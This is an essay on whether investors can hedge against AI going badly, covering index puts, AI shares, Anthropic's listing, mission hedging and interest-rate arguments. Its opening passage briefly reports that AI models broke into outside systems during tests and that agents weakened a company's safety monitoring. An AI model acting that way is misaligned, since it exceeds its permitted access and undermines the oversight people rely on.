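The market effect of the break-in at Hugging Face is hard to isolate because chip shares sold off and an investment fund collapsed in the same month, July. The implied volatility of a fund that holds chip shares reached 59 percent in the middle of the month, the highest in a year, according to *Week of 7/20/2026* (Xu, 2026). A week later, *Week of 7/27/2026* (Xu, 2026) described the VIX as "fairly muted at 18". Over the whole month, the S&P 500 fell by a fraction of a percent to about 7,490, and the VIX fell from 16.45 to 15.99. Whatever its effect on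 cybersecurity shares, the break-in had no apparent lasting effect on the index that Cowen's puts would cover.

On July 30, Anthropic began disclosing that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The S&P 500 rose 1.4 percent that day because Microsoft had reported good earnings, according to crossvol's *The binary resolved to the upside*. By August 17, the VIX was at 15.18, according to Cboe data.

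More disclosures followed from several companies, and on October 20 OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring. None set off a crash. The S&P 500 fell 1.2 percent on October 22, in a slump led by AI shares, and this was its worst day since July, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). So no disclosure between the start of August and October 21 came with a larger one-day fall.

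The big moves came in November and had other causes:

- On November 5, the S&P 500 dropped 4.36 percent and the Nasdaq 5.52 percent, as Fernández (2026), in *Wall Street Plunges 4.4% as Fear Gauge Jumps*, reports. The VIX leapt from 16.61 to 28.18, a rise that only two days since 1990 had exceeded, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *VIX Spiked 70% on November 5* (2026). The Democrats had just swept the midterm elections, and investors feared that they would regulate AI and restrict data centers, according to Compton (2026), in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*.
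- By November 11, the VIX was back at 17.49. Fears of regulation had eased, and so had worries about the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes' *VIX Index Falls to 19.9 as AI and Iran War Concerns Ease* (2026).
- On November 20, the VIX briefly passed 30 because investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off, as EconoTimes' *VIX Rises Above 30 as AI Investment Concerns Hit U.S. Tech Stocks* (2026) reports. The S&P 500 lost 3 percent that day and closed at 6,954.60, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *VIX just posted its 4th biggest weekly spike ever, up 86%* (2026).
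- By December 1, the VIX had dropped 34 percent in a week and the S&P 500 had climbed back to about 7,371, less than 2 percent below its level at the end of July.

Explanations of daily price moves are often guesswork, and Tiarsmith notes that nobody has confirmed the causes of November's swings. But the pattern fits the earlier table of futures. Investors sold when they thought politicians might halt AI or AI might disappoint, but mostly didn't react when AI systems misbehaved.

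This is evidence against the hope of profiting from early, minor warnings. It doesn't refute Cowen, who has much worse events in mind than break-ins that hurt few people and cost most listed companies nothing. The November falls also suggest how a warning might move share prices. If an incident frightened voters enough for Congress to stop the construction of data centers, AI shares could crash even though nobody had been hurt. People who fear AI and hold puts would then profit from a policy that many of them have been asking for.

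Suppose the example index falls from 100 to 90 within a month, a little more than the S&P 500 lost between November 4 and November 20, and the implied volatility of the put rises from 30 to 35 percent. The put is then worth about 1.10, three and a half times its price of 0.32, but the gain of 0.78 covers less than a tenth of the owner's loss on the index. An owner who held on for a larger crash would have lost most of that gain by early December.

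### If the crash takes years to arrive

A yearly put handles uncertain timing fairly well if its owner keeps renewing it, because each new strike price rises with the index. If the index triples from 100 to 300 and then halves within a year, a put bought at the start with a strike of 60 is worthless, but one renewed just before the fall with a strike of 180 pays 30. This is a large advantage over short selling, since the same boom would have ruined a short seller.

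Renewing the put each year doesn't protect against a slow decline, because the strike also falls with the index. If the index falls 25 percent in each of two years, it ends at about 56, and neither yearly put pays anything. A single two-year put with a strike of 60 would pay nearly 4, but it costs 1.27 by the same formula, about twice as much as two yearly puts.

Cowen is right that nobody needs a ten-year option to insure against a sudden catastrophe, but the price of renewing shorter options can jump. If a scare lifts implied volatility from 30 to 40 percent, the next put costs almost four times as much, so a fixed budget buys about a quarter of the protection when the danger looks most real. Investors who wait for clear evidence before buying will probably also pay far more.

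Paying premiums year after year also takes patience. At 0.32 percent a year, ten years without a crash would cost about 3 percent of the portfolio, which is bearable. At 1.21 percent a year, they would cost about 12 percent, and most people would probably have stopped buying puts by then.

### Would anyone pay?

The owner of a put relies on someone else to honor it. In the United States, a clearing house, the Options Clearing Corporation, stands between the buyers and sellers of listed options. It collects collateral from sellers as prices move, so a buyer doesn't depend on one seller staying solvent. This system has coped with severe crashes and would probably cope with a stock market panic over a dangerous AI.

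An AI catastrophe could damage the financial system. Attackers might disable exchanges, brokers or banks, and governments might suspend trading. The New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months in 1914, when war broke out in Europe. A put owner who plans to sell at the height of the panic needs the market to be open then. Inflation could also make the hedge fail, because a put's strike price is fixed in dollars. If a government prints money to hold the economy together, consumer prices may soar while the index never falls below the strike, leaving the put worthless at expiry.

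The more a catastrophe disrupts ordinary life, the less a put is worth. Cowen's trade therefore works best in a moderate disaster, one large enough to halve share prices but that leaves brokers and courts operating.

Krishnan considers whether a bank could build a better hedge. He thinks someone with a few million dollars to spend could order a custom "AI Collapse Linked Note". He also imagines a "Perennial AI Doom Swap", whose buyer pays premiums indefinitely and collects when a defined "event" occurs. A bank could divide the risk into layers, with misuse of AI at the bottom, biological disasters in the middle and the collapse of society at the top.

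Such a contract could pay out even if share prices don't fall, which no index put can do. It could therefore cover a future in which AI companies prosper while other people lose their incomes or their influence. It also solves the problem of timing, because it has no expiry date.

It is hard to define the event that should trigger a payout. A contract that pays when the index falls by half is just a put with a higher fee. If the contract instead pays when "AI causes a disaster", someone would have to decide whether AI was the cause, possibly years later and in court. A precise trigger, such as a number of deaths officially attributed to an AI system, might not cover the disaster that happens. Krishnan himself says that a bet requires a market with an agreed way of settling it.

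The buyer would also have to trust the bank to pay. A note is usually the bank's own debt, and a bank that had sold protection against the collapse of society might well fail in that collapse. Catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to cover hurricanes and earthquakes, reduce this risk. Investors put up the full payout in advance, a trust holds it in safe assets, and the investors lose it if the disaster strikes. In return, the insurer pays them a high rate of interest. A version for AI would be safer than Krishnan's swap, but it would be expensive because investors would have to tie up the full payout for as long as the cover lasts.

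Krishnan suggests that people who expect everyone to die without warning stake their time and reputation instead of money, by making specific predictions in public and trying to change people's minds.

### Who should buy them

A yearly chance of 1.6 percent is a high bar for beliefs that people usually state over a decade or more, since it amounts to about 15 percent over ten years. The next table converts the chance of a crash to 40 within ten years into an average return on each dollar of premium, assuming the chance is the same every year and the put pays only if that crash happens.

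| Chance of the crash within ten years | Yearly chance | Average payout per dollar at a premium of 0.32 | At a premium of 1.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | $0.32 | $0.08 |
| 10% | 1.0% | $0.66 | $0.17 |
| 20% | 2.2% | $1.39 | $0.36 |
| 50% | 6.7% | $4.20 | $1.10 |

Purely as a bet, the cheaper put is worth buying if the chance of a crash over ten years is at least about 15 percent, and the more expensive one if it is nearly 50 percent. The crash must also leave markets working and the investor alive. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, but expects nine out of ten catastrophes to come without warning, is expecting only a 5 percent chance of such a crash and belongs in the first row.

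A put can be worth buying as a hedge even if a crash is less likely. An investor with log utility and all their savings in the index would have 40 percent of their savings left after the crash, so an extra dollar would then be worth two and a half times as much to them as it is today. For this investor, a small first purchase of the cheaper put makes sense if the chance of the crash over ten years is above about 6 percent, and of the more expensive put if it is above about 22 percent. These thresholds are higher for someone who holds fewer shares or expects to live only a few months after the crash. They are lower for someone who would lose their job in the same crash, such as an employee of an AI company. The possibility of ordinary financial crises lowers the thresholds for everybody, because the put pays out in those too.

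Owning fewer shares also helps in slow declines and small crashes, needs no renewal, and doesn't depend on anybody honoring a contract. But an investor who thinks AI will probably make shares soar, with perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of a violent but survivable crash along the way, would give up a lot by selling. A cheap, far out-of-the-money put is better protection for that investor. Selling some shares is better for an investor who expects a long stagnation.

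The case for Cowen's trade thus depends on how much the options cost as well as on whether an investor expects a crash. Someone who expects the kind of crash he describes can still reasonably decline the trade if the implied volatility at the distant strike is 40 percent.

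## Do shares in AI companies protect against losses caused by AI?

Shares in AI companies might help if many people lose their wages to AI while share prices rise, a future in which put options would be useless. If a translator's clients switch to AI, some of the income the translator loses goes to the companies that sell it. The translator can buy a small stake in those companies in advance.

### A worker's hedge

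Suppose a worker has $100,000 in savings and expects to earn another $200,000 before retiring. AI has a 20 percent chance of taking over most of the job, which would cut those future earnings to $50,000. AI shares triple if that happens and halve if it doesn't, so their average return is zero. Cash keeps its value.

| Savings held in AI shares | Savings plus earnings if AI takes the job | If it doesn't |
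|---|---|---|
| None | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| 30% | $210,000 | $285,000 |
| 60% | $270,000 | $270,000 |
| 100% | $350,000 | $250,000 |

With log utility, the worker does best by putting 60 percent of savings into AI shares, which makes the two futures equally good. A retiree with the same savings and a safe pension does best by holding none, because for them the shares add risk without raising their average return.

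The worker should buy some shares even at a price that means losing money on average. Without any shares, an extra dollar does the worker twice as much good in the future where the job disappears as in the one where it survives, so a small first purchase makes sense until the shares cost a third more than their average payoff. The best amount drops quickly as the price rises. If the shares cost 20 percent more than their average payoff, the worker should put only 23 percent of savings into them.

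Shares in AI companies are a suitable hedge for people whose jobs AI threatens, but not for employees of those companies, whose pay and job prospects already rise and fall with the shares. Yglesias heard people worried about AI advise taking a job at Anthropic and being paid in stock. That advice was a good bet on AI, but it left those who followed it less protected if AI disappointed.

AI shares protect the worker only if they rise in the same future in which wages fall. If they halve in that future, perhaps because other companies succeed instead, the worker with 60 percent in AI shares ends up with 120,000 dollars, less than if they had bought none.

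### What the insurance costs

If many people want this protection, they will bid up its price. Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* calculates by how much. In the model, a typical household gets a share of total consumption, and a group of AI owners gets the rest. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a jump in AI that raises total consumption by half but cuts the household's consumption by a quarter. The household can buy listed AI shares, but not founders' stakes, shares in private companies, or shares in companies that don't exist yet.

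AI shares initially pay 15 percent of all dividends, and a singularity raises this to 32 percent. Since total dividends also grow by half, AI dividends rise 3.2-fold and other dividends only 1.2-fold. The household is quite averse to risk (γ = 4), so when a singularity cuts its consumption by 25 percent, the value to it of an extra dollar (its marginal utility) is multiplied by 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.16.

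The model's approximate formula for the price of a share, divided by its yearly dividend, is

P/D = A / (1 − A), where A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × 3.16 × G]

Here p is the yearly chance of a singularity, ξ is the fraction of singularities that cause extinction, and G is the jump in the share's dividend, either 3.2 or 1.2. The household's patience β is 0.96 and normal growth g is 2 percent. A is what the household would pay today for next year's dividend, per dollar of this year's dividend. On the same basis, the following year's dividend is worth A², and all future dividends together are worth A/(1 − A).

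With p at 1 percent and no extinction, A is 0.987 for AI shares and 0.930 for the others, and the formula gives price-dividend ratios of about 76 and 13. The 76 is far too high. The formula treats every later singularity as another 3.2-fold jump in AI dividends, but once AI shares pay 32 percent of all dividends, the next one can raise them only about 2.1-fold. Chen's paper therefore also solves the model exactly, working backward from a point where AI shares pay nearly all dividends:

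| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio | Ratio if one singularity in five causes extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

A 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity thus makes AI shares about twice as expensive, relative to their dividends, as other shares. Most of this gap comes from the demand for protection. If the household's consumption didn't fall in a singularity, the same equations would give price-dividend ratios of about 11.8 for AI shares and 9.7 for the others. This smaller gap would remain because AI dividends are expected to grow faster.

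Extinction risk shrinks the gap because it removes futures in which AI shares pay the most. Someone who expects powerful AI to kill everyone should therefore pay less for this hedge than someone who expects it only to take people's jobs.

Investors who hold AI shares as insurance earn lower returns in years without a singularity. With a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction, AI shares in the model return 5.8 percent in such a year, and other shares return 9.7 percent. After ten such years, a dollar in AI shares grows to 1.77 dollars and a dollar in other shares to 2.52. In the year of a singularity, AI shares multiply their owner's money by about 2.5 and other shares by 1.3.

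The model also shows why this insurance can't work for everybody. The household's 25 percent loss already includes the returns on its shares. A single worker can buy more AI shares from a retiree who needs them less, but typical households can't all do this at once. They would have to buy from the AI owners, and in the model they can't buy what those owners hold privately.

It is hard to tell how much of the high price of real AI shares comes from hedging. Chen notes that the Nasdaq Composite has risen roughly 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth or a bubble would also explain that.

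AI agents wrote most of the paper. That matters little for the price of 26.5, since anyone can check it from the equations with a page of arithmetic, but it matters more for Proposition 3. Under that proposition, households that can't insure themselves may prefer to block AI even when its total benefits exceed its costs. Chen writes in the preface that the proposition is incorrect as written, because the specification should have removed extinction risk from that part of the model, and that the AI agents testing the paper missed the mistake. According to Chen, the proposition holds without extinction risk.

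### What Anthropic's listing changes

When Chen's paper appeared in July 2026, nobody could buy Anthropic's shares on an exchange. They began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the initial public offering (IPO), and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion worth in a private sale.

Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in Anthropic, a central AI company. However, the public bought only about 8 percent of the company, based on the share count in Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, and less than a fifth of the offering went to individual investors. Founders, employees and earlier backers hold most of the rest, and the limits on selling their shares expire in stages until November 2027. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warns that the price may fall as more shares become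 tradable.

Many people owned a little of Anthropic before it listed without knowing it, because broad index funds hold Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 percent and 13.4 percent of the company (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). More people will own it directly after December 21, when it joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on Nasdaq. Funds with over 800 billion dollars follow the index, and they may have to buy around 6 billion dollars of Anthropic's shares (Inquisitr, *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected*, 2026). At that rate, someone with 100,000 dollars in such a fund will own about 750 dollars of Anthropic. If the shares then rose tenfold, they would gain less than 7,000 dollars, which wouldn't replace many months of lost wages. Anyone who wants a real hedge would need to put a larger share of their money into AI companies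 than an index fund does.

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI remains private and plans to list in 2027. Investors also can't buy shares in companies that haven't been founded yet, so they can't hedge against future innovators that way. Chen's paper takes this point from the economists Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, who argued it in 2012. Anthropic's listing therefore weakens the assumption that households can't trade the most important AI equity, but doesn't remove it.

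The offering also came late. Private investors had valued Anthropic at 965 billion dollars in May, so almost all the gains from its first trillion dollars of value went to people who already owned shares. At the offering price, the company was worth about 1.1 trillion dollars. For its shares to triple, as in the worker's example, it would have to be worth about 3.3 trillion.

That is a demanding target because investors have already priced in enormous growth. The data company PitchBook (2026) estimated that even the May valuation required revenue of 345 to 450 billion dollars in 2030. Bercea puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at about 81 billion dollars in October 2026, so it would have to grow four- to sixfold. The hedge pays well only if AI does better than investors already expect. If AI advances exactly as fast as they expect, a worker could lose their job to it while the shares earn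 only an ordinary return.

The shares opened at 111.50 dollars and ended their second day of trading at about 88, so anyone who bought at the opening price had lost about a fifth of their money. On the first day, major American share indexes also fell to seven-month lows because investors worried about the outlook for AI, according to Stan. A worker who fears being replaced can tolerate losses that occur because AI disappoints, since it is then less likely to take their job.

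### When AI succeeds and its shareholders don't

AI could replace many workers without making its owners rich. If several companies sell equally good systems, competition may push prices down close to the cost of running the systems. A translator replaced by AI, for example, would then lose their wage, while customers would get cheap translations and the AI companies would earn very little.

The blog post *Mission Hedgers Want to Hedge Quantity, Not Price* (MichaelDickens, 2021) uses oil to illustrate the general problem. Someone worried about climate change cares how much oil people burn, but can invest only in things whose value depends on the price of oil. Similarly, a worker cares how much work AI does, but can buy only a share of AI companies' profits.

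Small changes in profit margins could greatly change what an AI company is worth. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic kept about 44 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 after the direct costs of providing its services. It also estimated that the company would be worth 70 to 81 percent less if that figure dropped below 35 percent. A price war could cause such a drop while also bringing AI into more workplaces and putting more people out of work. Anthropic itself doesn't sound sure of its lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's IPO filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself.

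Owning shares in many companies gives partial protection. Anthropic has committed to spend about 900 billion dollars, nearly all of it on computing, so suppliers of chips and data centers could do well even if Anthropic loses a price war. Bercea warns that shares in such companies are a poor substitute for Anthropic's own, which matters to someone who wants to bet on Anthropic. But a worker who wants to hedge against AI in general, whoever sells it, is better off with a mix. The mix still fails if the profits go to private companies or if AI becomes so cheap that no company makes much profit. In the second case, the worker at least gets some of the benefit as a customer.

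Governments could also take part of the gains. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American sovereign wealth fund, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported amid growing public discontent with AI. Bercea notes that the Pentagon had earlier suggested it could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic lift limits on military and surveillance uses of its models.

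A tax on AI profits might not be bad for a worker who owns AI shares, provided the government gives the money to people who have lost their wages. It would be bad if the government spent the money on something else. Chen considers an extreme case in which total consumption grows tenfold but the household's consumption halves. If the government takes 30 percent of what the AI owners would consume and wastes more than a quarter of that, the household still consumes 3.5 times as much as before the singularity. Transfers on that scale would protect people who never had savings to invest and reduce the need for AI shares as a hedge.

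Shareholders also depend on whoever controls the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and that a trust without a financial interest elects a majority of the board. The directors have to balance profits against the company's mission of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people the company affects. Public shareholders can't force such a company to pay dividends. This may be good for safety, but it makes shareholders less certain to be paid. If a few people, or AI systems themselves, come to hold most of the power, shareholders will receive only what those in power choose to give them.

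### Donors who want money when AI goes badly

Donors can use the same logic for a cause. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2015) shows that it can be better for a charitable foundation to own more of a company whose activities it opposes than an ordinary investor would, a strategy called mission hedging. Many foundations instead refuse to own any shares in such companies. A foundation that fights climate change and owns oil shares will have more money if people burn more oil, which may be when its money is most useful.

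*A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt, 2018) extended the idea to other causes, including AI risk. A donor to AI safety research would buy technology shares and give away the gains if AI advances quickly. Hillebrandt's strategy requires efficient markets, so that buying the shares doesn't help the company much. Ideally, the company should also cause the problem, not just do well at the same time.

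Jonathan Harris, whose Total Portfolio Project helps altruistic investors, refined the argument. He argues that an investment should pay off in futures where a dollar does more good, which are not always the worst ones. For example, money can't help if a catastrophe is already unstoppable. Harris therefore prefers the broader term "mission-correlated investing".

The condition for beating a diversified portfolio follows from a formula. Let W be the donor's wealth in each future and c the good that one dollar does there. If the donor is too small to affect c, the average amount of good done is

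E[W × c] = E[W] × E[c] + Cov(W, c)

where the covariance is positive if wealth tends to be high when dollars do a lot of good. A mission hedge usually has a lower average return than the best diversified portfolio, which makes the first term smaller. It is worth holding if the gain in the covariance is larger than that loss.

Suppose fast and slow progress in AI are equally likely, and a donor has 1 million dollars. The good done is in arbitrary units.

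| Portfolio | Value if AI is fast | Value if AI is slow | Average good if a dollar does 4 times as much when AI is fast | Average good if a dollar does 4 times as much when AI is slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $3.0 million | $0.5 million | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Broad index | $2.0 million | $1.6 million | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The index has the higher average value, at 1.8 million against 1.75 million for the AI shares. The AI shares still do more good if a dollar is worth over 10 percent more when AI progress is fast than when it is slow. If the AI shares were more expensive and reached only 2.5 million in the fast case, a dollar would have to be worth over 2.2 times as much in that case as in the slow one.

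It is unclear whether money for AI safety does more good if AI advances quickly. The danger would be closer and the research more urgent, but new grants might have too little time to produce results. The field could also have plenty of money in the futures where AI shares have done well, if Anthropic's newly rich employees become large donors. A donor who funds retraining for displaced workers has a stronger case for holding AI shares, because the need for retraining grows as more people lose their jobs.

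### Does buying AI shares speed AI up?

Some people who fear AI would feel wrong owning shares in AI companies. The practical objection is that their money helps to build a dangerous technology.

When someone buys shares on an exchange, most of the money goes to another investor. Zinner notes that the swings in Anthropic's share price after the offering didn't change how much the company had raised. If a worried investor doesn't buy the shares, someone else will own them, probably at almost the same price.

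Buying shares in the offering itself did give the company money to spend. Anthropic received about 91.6 billion dollars from the public and intends to spend part of it on computing. Demand from investors as a group also increased the amount raised. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares for 70 to 78 dollars each, but it sold 980 million for 83 dollars, not counting the underwriters' extra shares. That brought in roughly 20 billion dollars more than the original plan would have at the middle of its price range.

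Later buyers have a weaker effect of the same kind. A higher share price lets a company raise more the next time it sells shares, and makes it cheaper to pay employees in stock. A single small investor's effect is tiny. Even if each dollar of shares bought on the exchange eventually gave the company an extra cent, a donor who gives the gains to a much smaller field, such as safety research, would probably do more good than harm. A worker who buys shares only to protect their income doesn't do that offsetting good, but the harm is just as small. Larger investors have more effect, and someone who funds a young AI company that would otherwise struggle to find money can't assume the harm is small.

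Hopes of influencing the company from inside don't add much in Anthropic's case, given the founders' votes and the trust's power over the board.

Owning AI shares might also influence the owner's judgment. A donor who campaigns for a pause in AI development while holding AI shares will lose money if the campaign succeeds. This is how a hedge should work, because the donor needs the money less after a pause. But the financial stake is awkward for someone whose advice on AI policy other people have to trust.

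### Calls on the whole index

Some of the worried people Yglesias knows recommend investing heavily in out-of-the-money index calls. Buyers don't have to guess which AI company will win.

A one-year call with a strike of 130 on an index at 100 costs about 0.44 under the Black–Scholes formula, assuming an implied volatility of 15 percent, an interest rate of 4 percent and dividends of 1 percent. If the index doubles within the year, the call pays 70, or about 160 times the premium, so it breaks even on average if the yearly chance of a doubling is around 0.6 percent. At an implied volatility of 20 percent, the premium rises to about 1.35 and the required chance to nearly 2 percent.

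At the lower price, these calls are cheap insurance for a worker who expects to lose their job in a sudden boom. Calls covering $100,000 of the index would cost about $440 a year and pay $70,000 if the index doubled. Inflation can also help, because the strike price is fixed in dollars and the index may rise with other prices.

However, calls that pay only after a sharp rise can miss a gradual boom. If the index rises 25 percent a year for five years, it roughly triples, but one-year calls bought each year with a strike 30 percent above the index never pay anything. AI could take a lot of jobs in those five years. An investor who owns the index gets the whole gain, and longer-dated calls would capture much of it but cost more.

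The calls also fail if AI makes money only for companies outside the index, or if it enriches a few companies in the index while ruining many others. AI shares are the better hedge in the second case, as long as the worker owns shares in the few companies that gain.

The advice to take a large position is hard to defend as insurance. An investor who spends 5 percent of their savings on call options every year and waits ten years for a boom will have lost 40 percent of their savings, before counting returns on the rest. Few workers need to bet that much to protect their wages, and those who do bet that much are counting on the boom coming soon.

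## Would interest rates be high if investors expected transformative AI?

AI shares do best if AI goes well, and put options pay off only in a crash that people survive. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish instead based their January 2023 argument on bonds, because interest rates should rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. The argument starts from what investors would do if they expected either outcome. Whether a few well-informed traders could move prices against everyone else is a separate question.

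### Why people save less if they expect to be rich or dead

Suppose someone can lend a dollar for a year at a real interest rate r. They give up what the dollar would buy today and get back 1 + r dollars next year. They care less about next year, by a rate ρ that covers both impatience and the chance of dying before then. If u′ stands for marginal utility, they are just willing to lend when

u′(consumption today) = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ) × u′(consumption next year)

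Economists usually assume that marginal utility falls by about σ percent when consumption rises by 1 percent. If consumption grows at a rate g, next year's marginal utility is therefore today's divided by (1 + g)^σ. Substituting this and cancelling gives

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ

For small numbers, this is close to r = ρ + σg, which economists call the Ramsey rule. With ρ = 0.01 and σ = 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

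The risk of extinction raises ρ. If humanity has a 5 percent chance of dying out each year, lenders want about 5 percentage points more interest to make up for the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy the money when a loan comes due. At 2 percent growth, this raises the rate from 3 to about 8 percent.

A person who finds the interest rate too low can save less, but not everyone can do this at once, because somebody has to own the existing bonds. If everyone tries, bond prices fall and yields rise until people are willing to hold the bonds.

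### What different timelines imply

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so Chow and colleagues applied the rule to a range of dates. They started from a smoothed version of Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast, with a 2 percent chance of arrival each year until 2030, 3 percent through 2036 and 4 percent through 2052. In their model, aligned AI, which shares human values, raises growth from 1.8 to 30 percent a year, while unaligned AI kills everyone. They assumed a 15 percent chance that the AI is unaligned.

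| Belief about transformative AI | 30-year real rate in the model |
|---|---|
| It never arrives | 2.8% |
| 10% chance by 2043 | 3.3% |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 3.9% |
| Cotra's forecast (about 45% by 2043) | 5.9% |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 9.3% |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 15.8% |

The actual 30-year rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. The model gives too high a rate even without transformative AI, a known fault of such simple models, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the levels. Cotra's forecast adds about 3 percentage points, and a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2027 adds 13. Real rates in the essay's data had never exceeded 5 percent, so the essay concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines. Cotra's forecast still raises the rate by 2.1 points if the model includes a 20 percent chance that the economy stagnates by 2053.

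Whether the AI is friendly makes little difference to the interest rate, which rises only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent as the chance of misalignment goes from 0 to 100 percent. Under Cotra's forecast, there is about a 37 percent chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived after 30 years. If its arrival always means extinction, a 30-year bond is useful to its owner only in that 37 percent of cases. Making up for the rest takes about 3.5 percentage points of extra interest a year, which raises the rate from 2.8 to 6.3 percent. If AI makes everyone rich instead, consumption grows almost 14-fold in ten years, so the bond's payment is worth almost as little to its owner as it would be in the case of extinction. For the same reason, the speed of takeoff matters little, provided that people become rich or die well before the bond matures.

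Low interest rates are much better evidence against the idea that investors are confident transformative AI will arrive soon than against the idea that they see a modest chance of it. An investor who sees a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years, and thinks a bond would be worthless afterward, needs only about 1.1 percentage points of extra interest a year on a ten-year bond. At a 50 percent chance, they need over 7.

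### Do interest rates follow expected growth?

Chow and colleagues compared real yields on inflation-linked bonds with economic growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. They used data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, starting in 1985 at the earliest. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. Based on a line fitted to these data, the American ten-year yield at the end of 2022 implied annual growth of 2.6 percent, far below 30 percent. Yields on ordinary bonds showed a similar relationship with growth in 39 countries since 1954, when neither was adjusted for inflation.

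The sample is smaller than it looks because the American bonds cover only about two separate decades, the British ones cover about three, and growth in these countries tends to move together. Yields and growth also both fell over much of the period, and an aging population might have caused both declines. None of these economies grew at close to 30 percent a year, so applying the pattern to transformative AI requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

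Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) try to fix some of these problems in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic version of the argument. They compare changes in professional forecasts of long-term growth with changes in real rates. They also use shocks from new patents, which change expected growth for reasons that have little to do with interest rates. For countries without inflation-linked bonds, they subtract forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary yields, which extends the data to 89 countries. They find a clear link between expected growth and long-term real rates, contrary to some other recent research. According to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish still argue in a 2026 version that both rapid growth and extinction risk would raise rates.

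This is better evidence of cause and effect, but it still concerns ordinary variations in growth. Only long-term interest rates are useful for judging what growth investors expect, because over a year or two high rates slow the economy and so can accompany lower growth.

There is less evidence on extinction. The 2023 essay found almost no research on how the risk of it affects interest rates, so it relies on studies of people who expect to die early. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but they can't show what happens to interest rates when everyone expects to die early.

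Some bond prices also have little to do with forecasts. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4 percent, so anyone who holds it to maturity will lose about 70 percent of their purchasing power. Under the rule with ρ = 0.01 and σ = 1, the bond's buyers must have expected consumption to shrink by 3.4 percent a year for 50 years. More likely, British pension funds buy such bonds to match the pensions they have promised, whatever they think about growth.

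### What if people need money after AI arrives?

The argument assumes that a dollar will do its owner little good once transformative AI exists. If AI leaves many people alive but poorer, a dollar will do them more good than it does today, so fear of AI will make them save more.

The table shows how much this matters for an investor who sees a 30 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years. The calculations use logarithmic utility and a ten-year real rate of 3 percent without AI.

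| The investor's situation after AI arrives | Value of an extra dollar, compared with a future without AI | Ten-year real rate they require |
|---|---|---|
| Dead, or so rich that money hardly matters | 0 | 6.7% |
| Twice as rich | 0.5 | 4.7% |
| No richer or poorer | 1 | 3.0% |
| Half as rich | 2 | 0.3% |
| A third as rich | 3 | −1.7% |

Fear of a disaster that people survive therefore has the opposite effect on rates from fear of extinction. Chow and colleagues accept this, noting that economists expect such disasters to lower real rates because people save as a precaution. The two fears can cancel out. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years, and another 10 percent chance of a disaster that halves their consumption, requires the same rate as someone who isn't worried at all. Interest rates could therefore be ordinary even if most investors dreaded AI.

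Rates might also stay low if AI enriches only a few people. The essay responds that asset prices mostly reflect the preferences of the wealthy, and that people who expect a fortune will want to borrow against it. It also argues that the economy couldn't grow by 30 percent a year without benefiting nearly everyone. This second argument is weak because total consumption can rise sharply while ordinary households lose out, as in Chen's extreme case.

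The first reply is right if the future winners can borrow. Suppose workers now consume 70 and AI owners 30. In ten years, total consumption doubles to 200, but workers receive 35 of it and owners 165. If everyone has log utility, discounts the future by 1 percent a year and can borrow freely, the interest rate depends only on total growth and is 8.2 percent a year. The owners borrow 25 from the workers today and repay 55 in ten years. If the owners can't borrow, the workers have nobody to lend to, and the rate has to fall to −5.8 percent a year before they stop trying to save.

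In practice, wealthy people can sell bonds they own, which pushes up yields just as borrowing would. But few know that they will gain from AI, and a fortune that depends on AI's success is poor security for a loan that has to be repaid even if AI fails. The more these limits reduce bond sales and borrowing, the lower interest rates will be.

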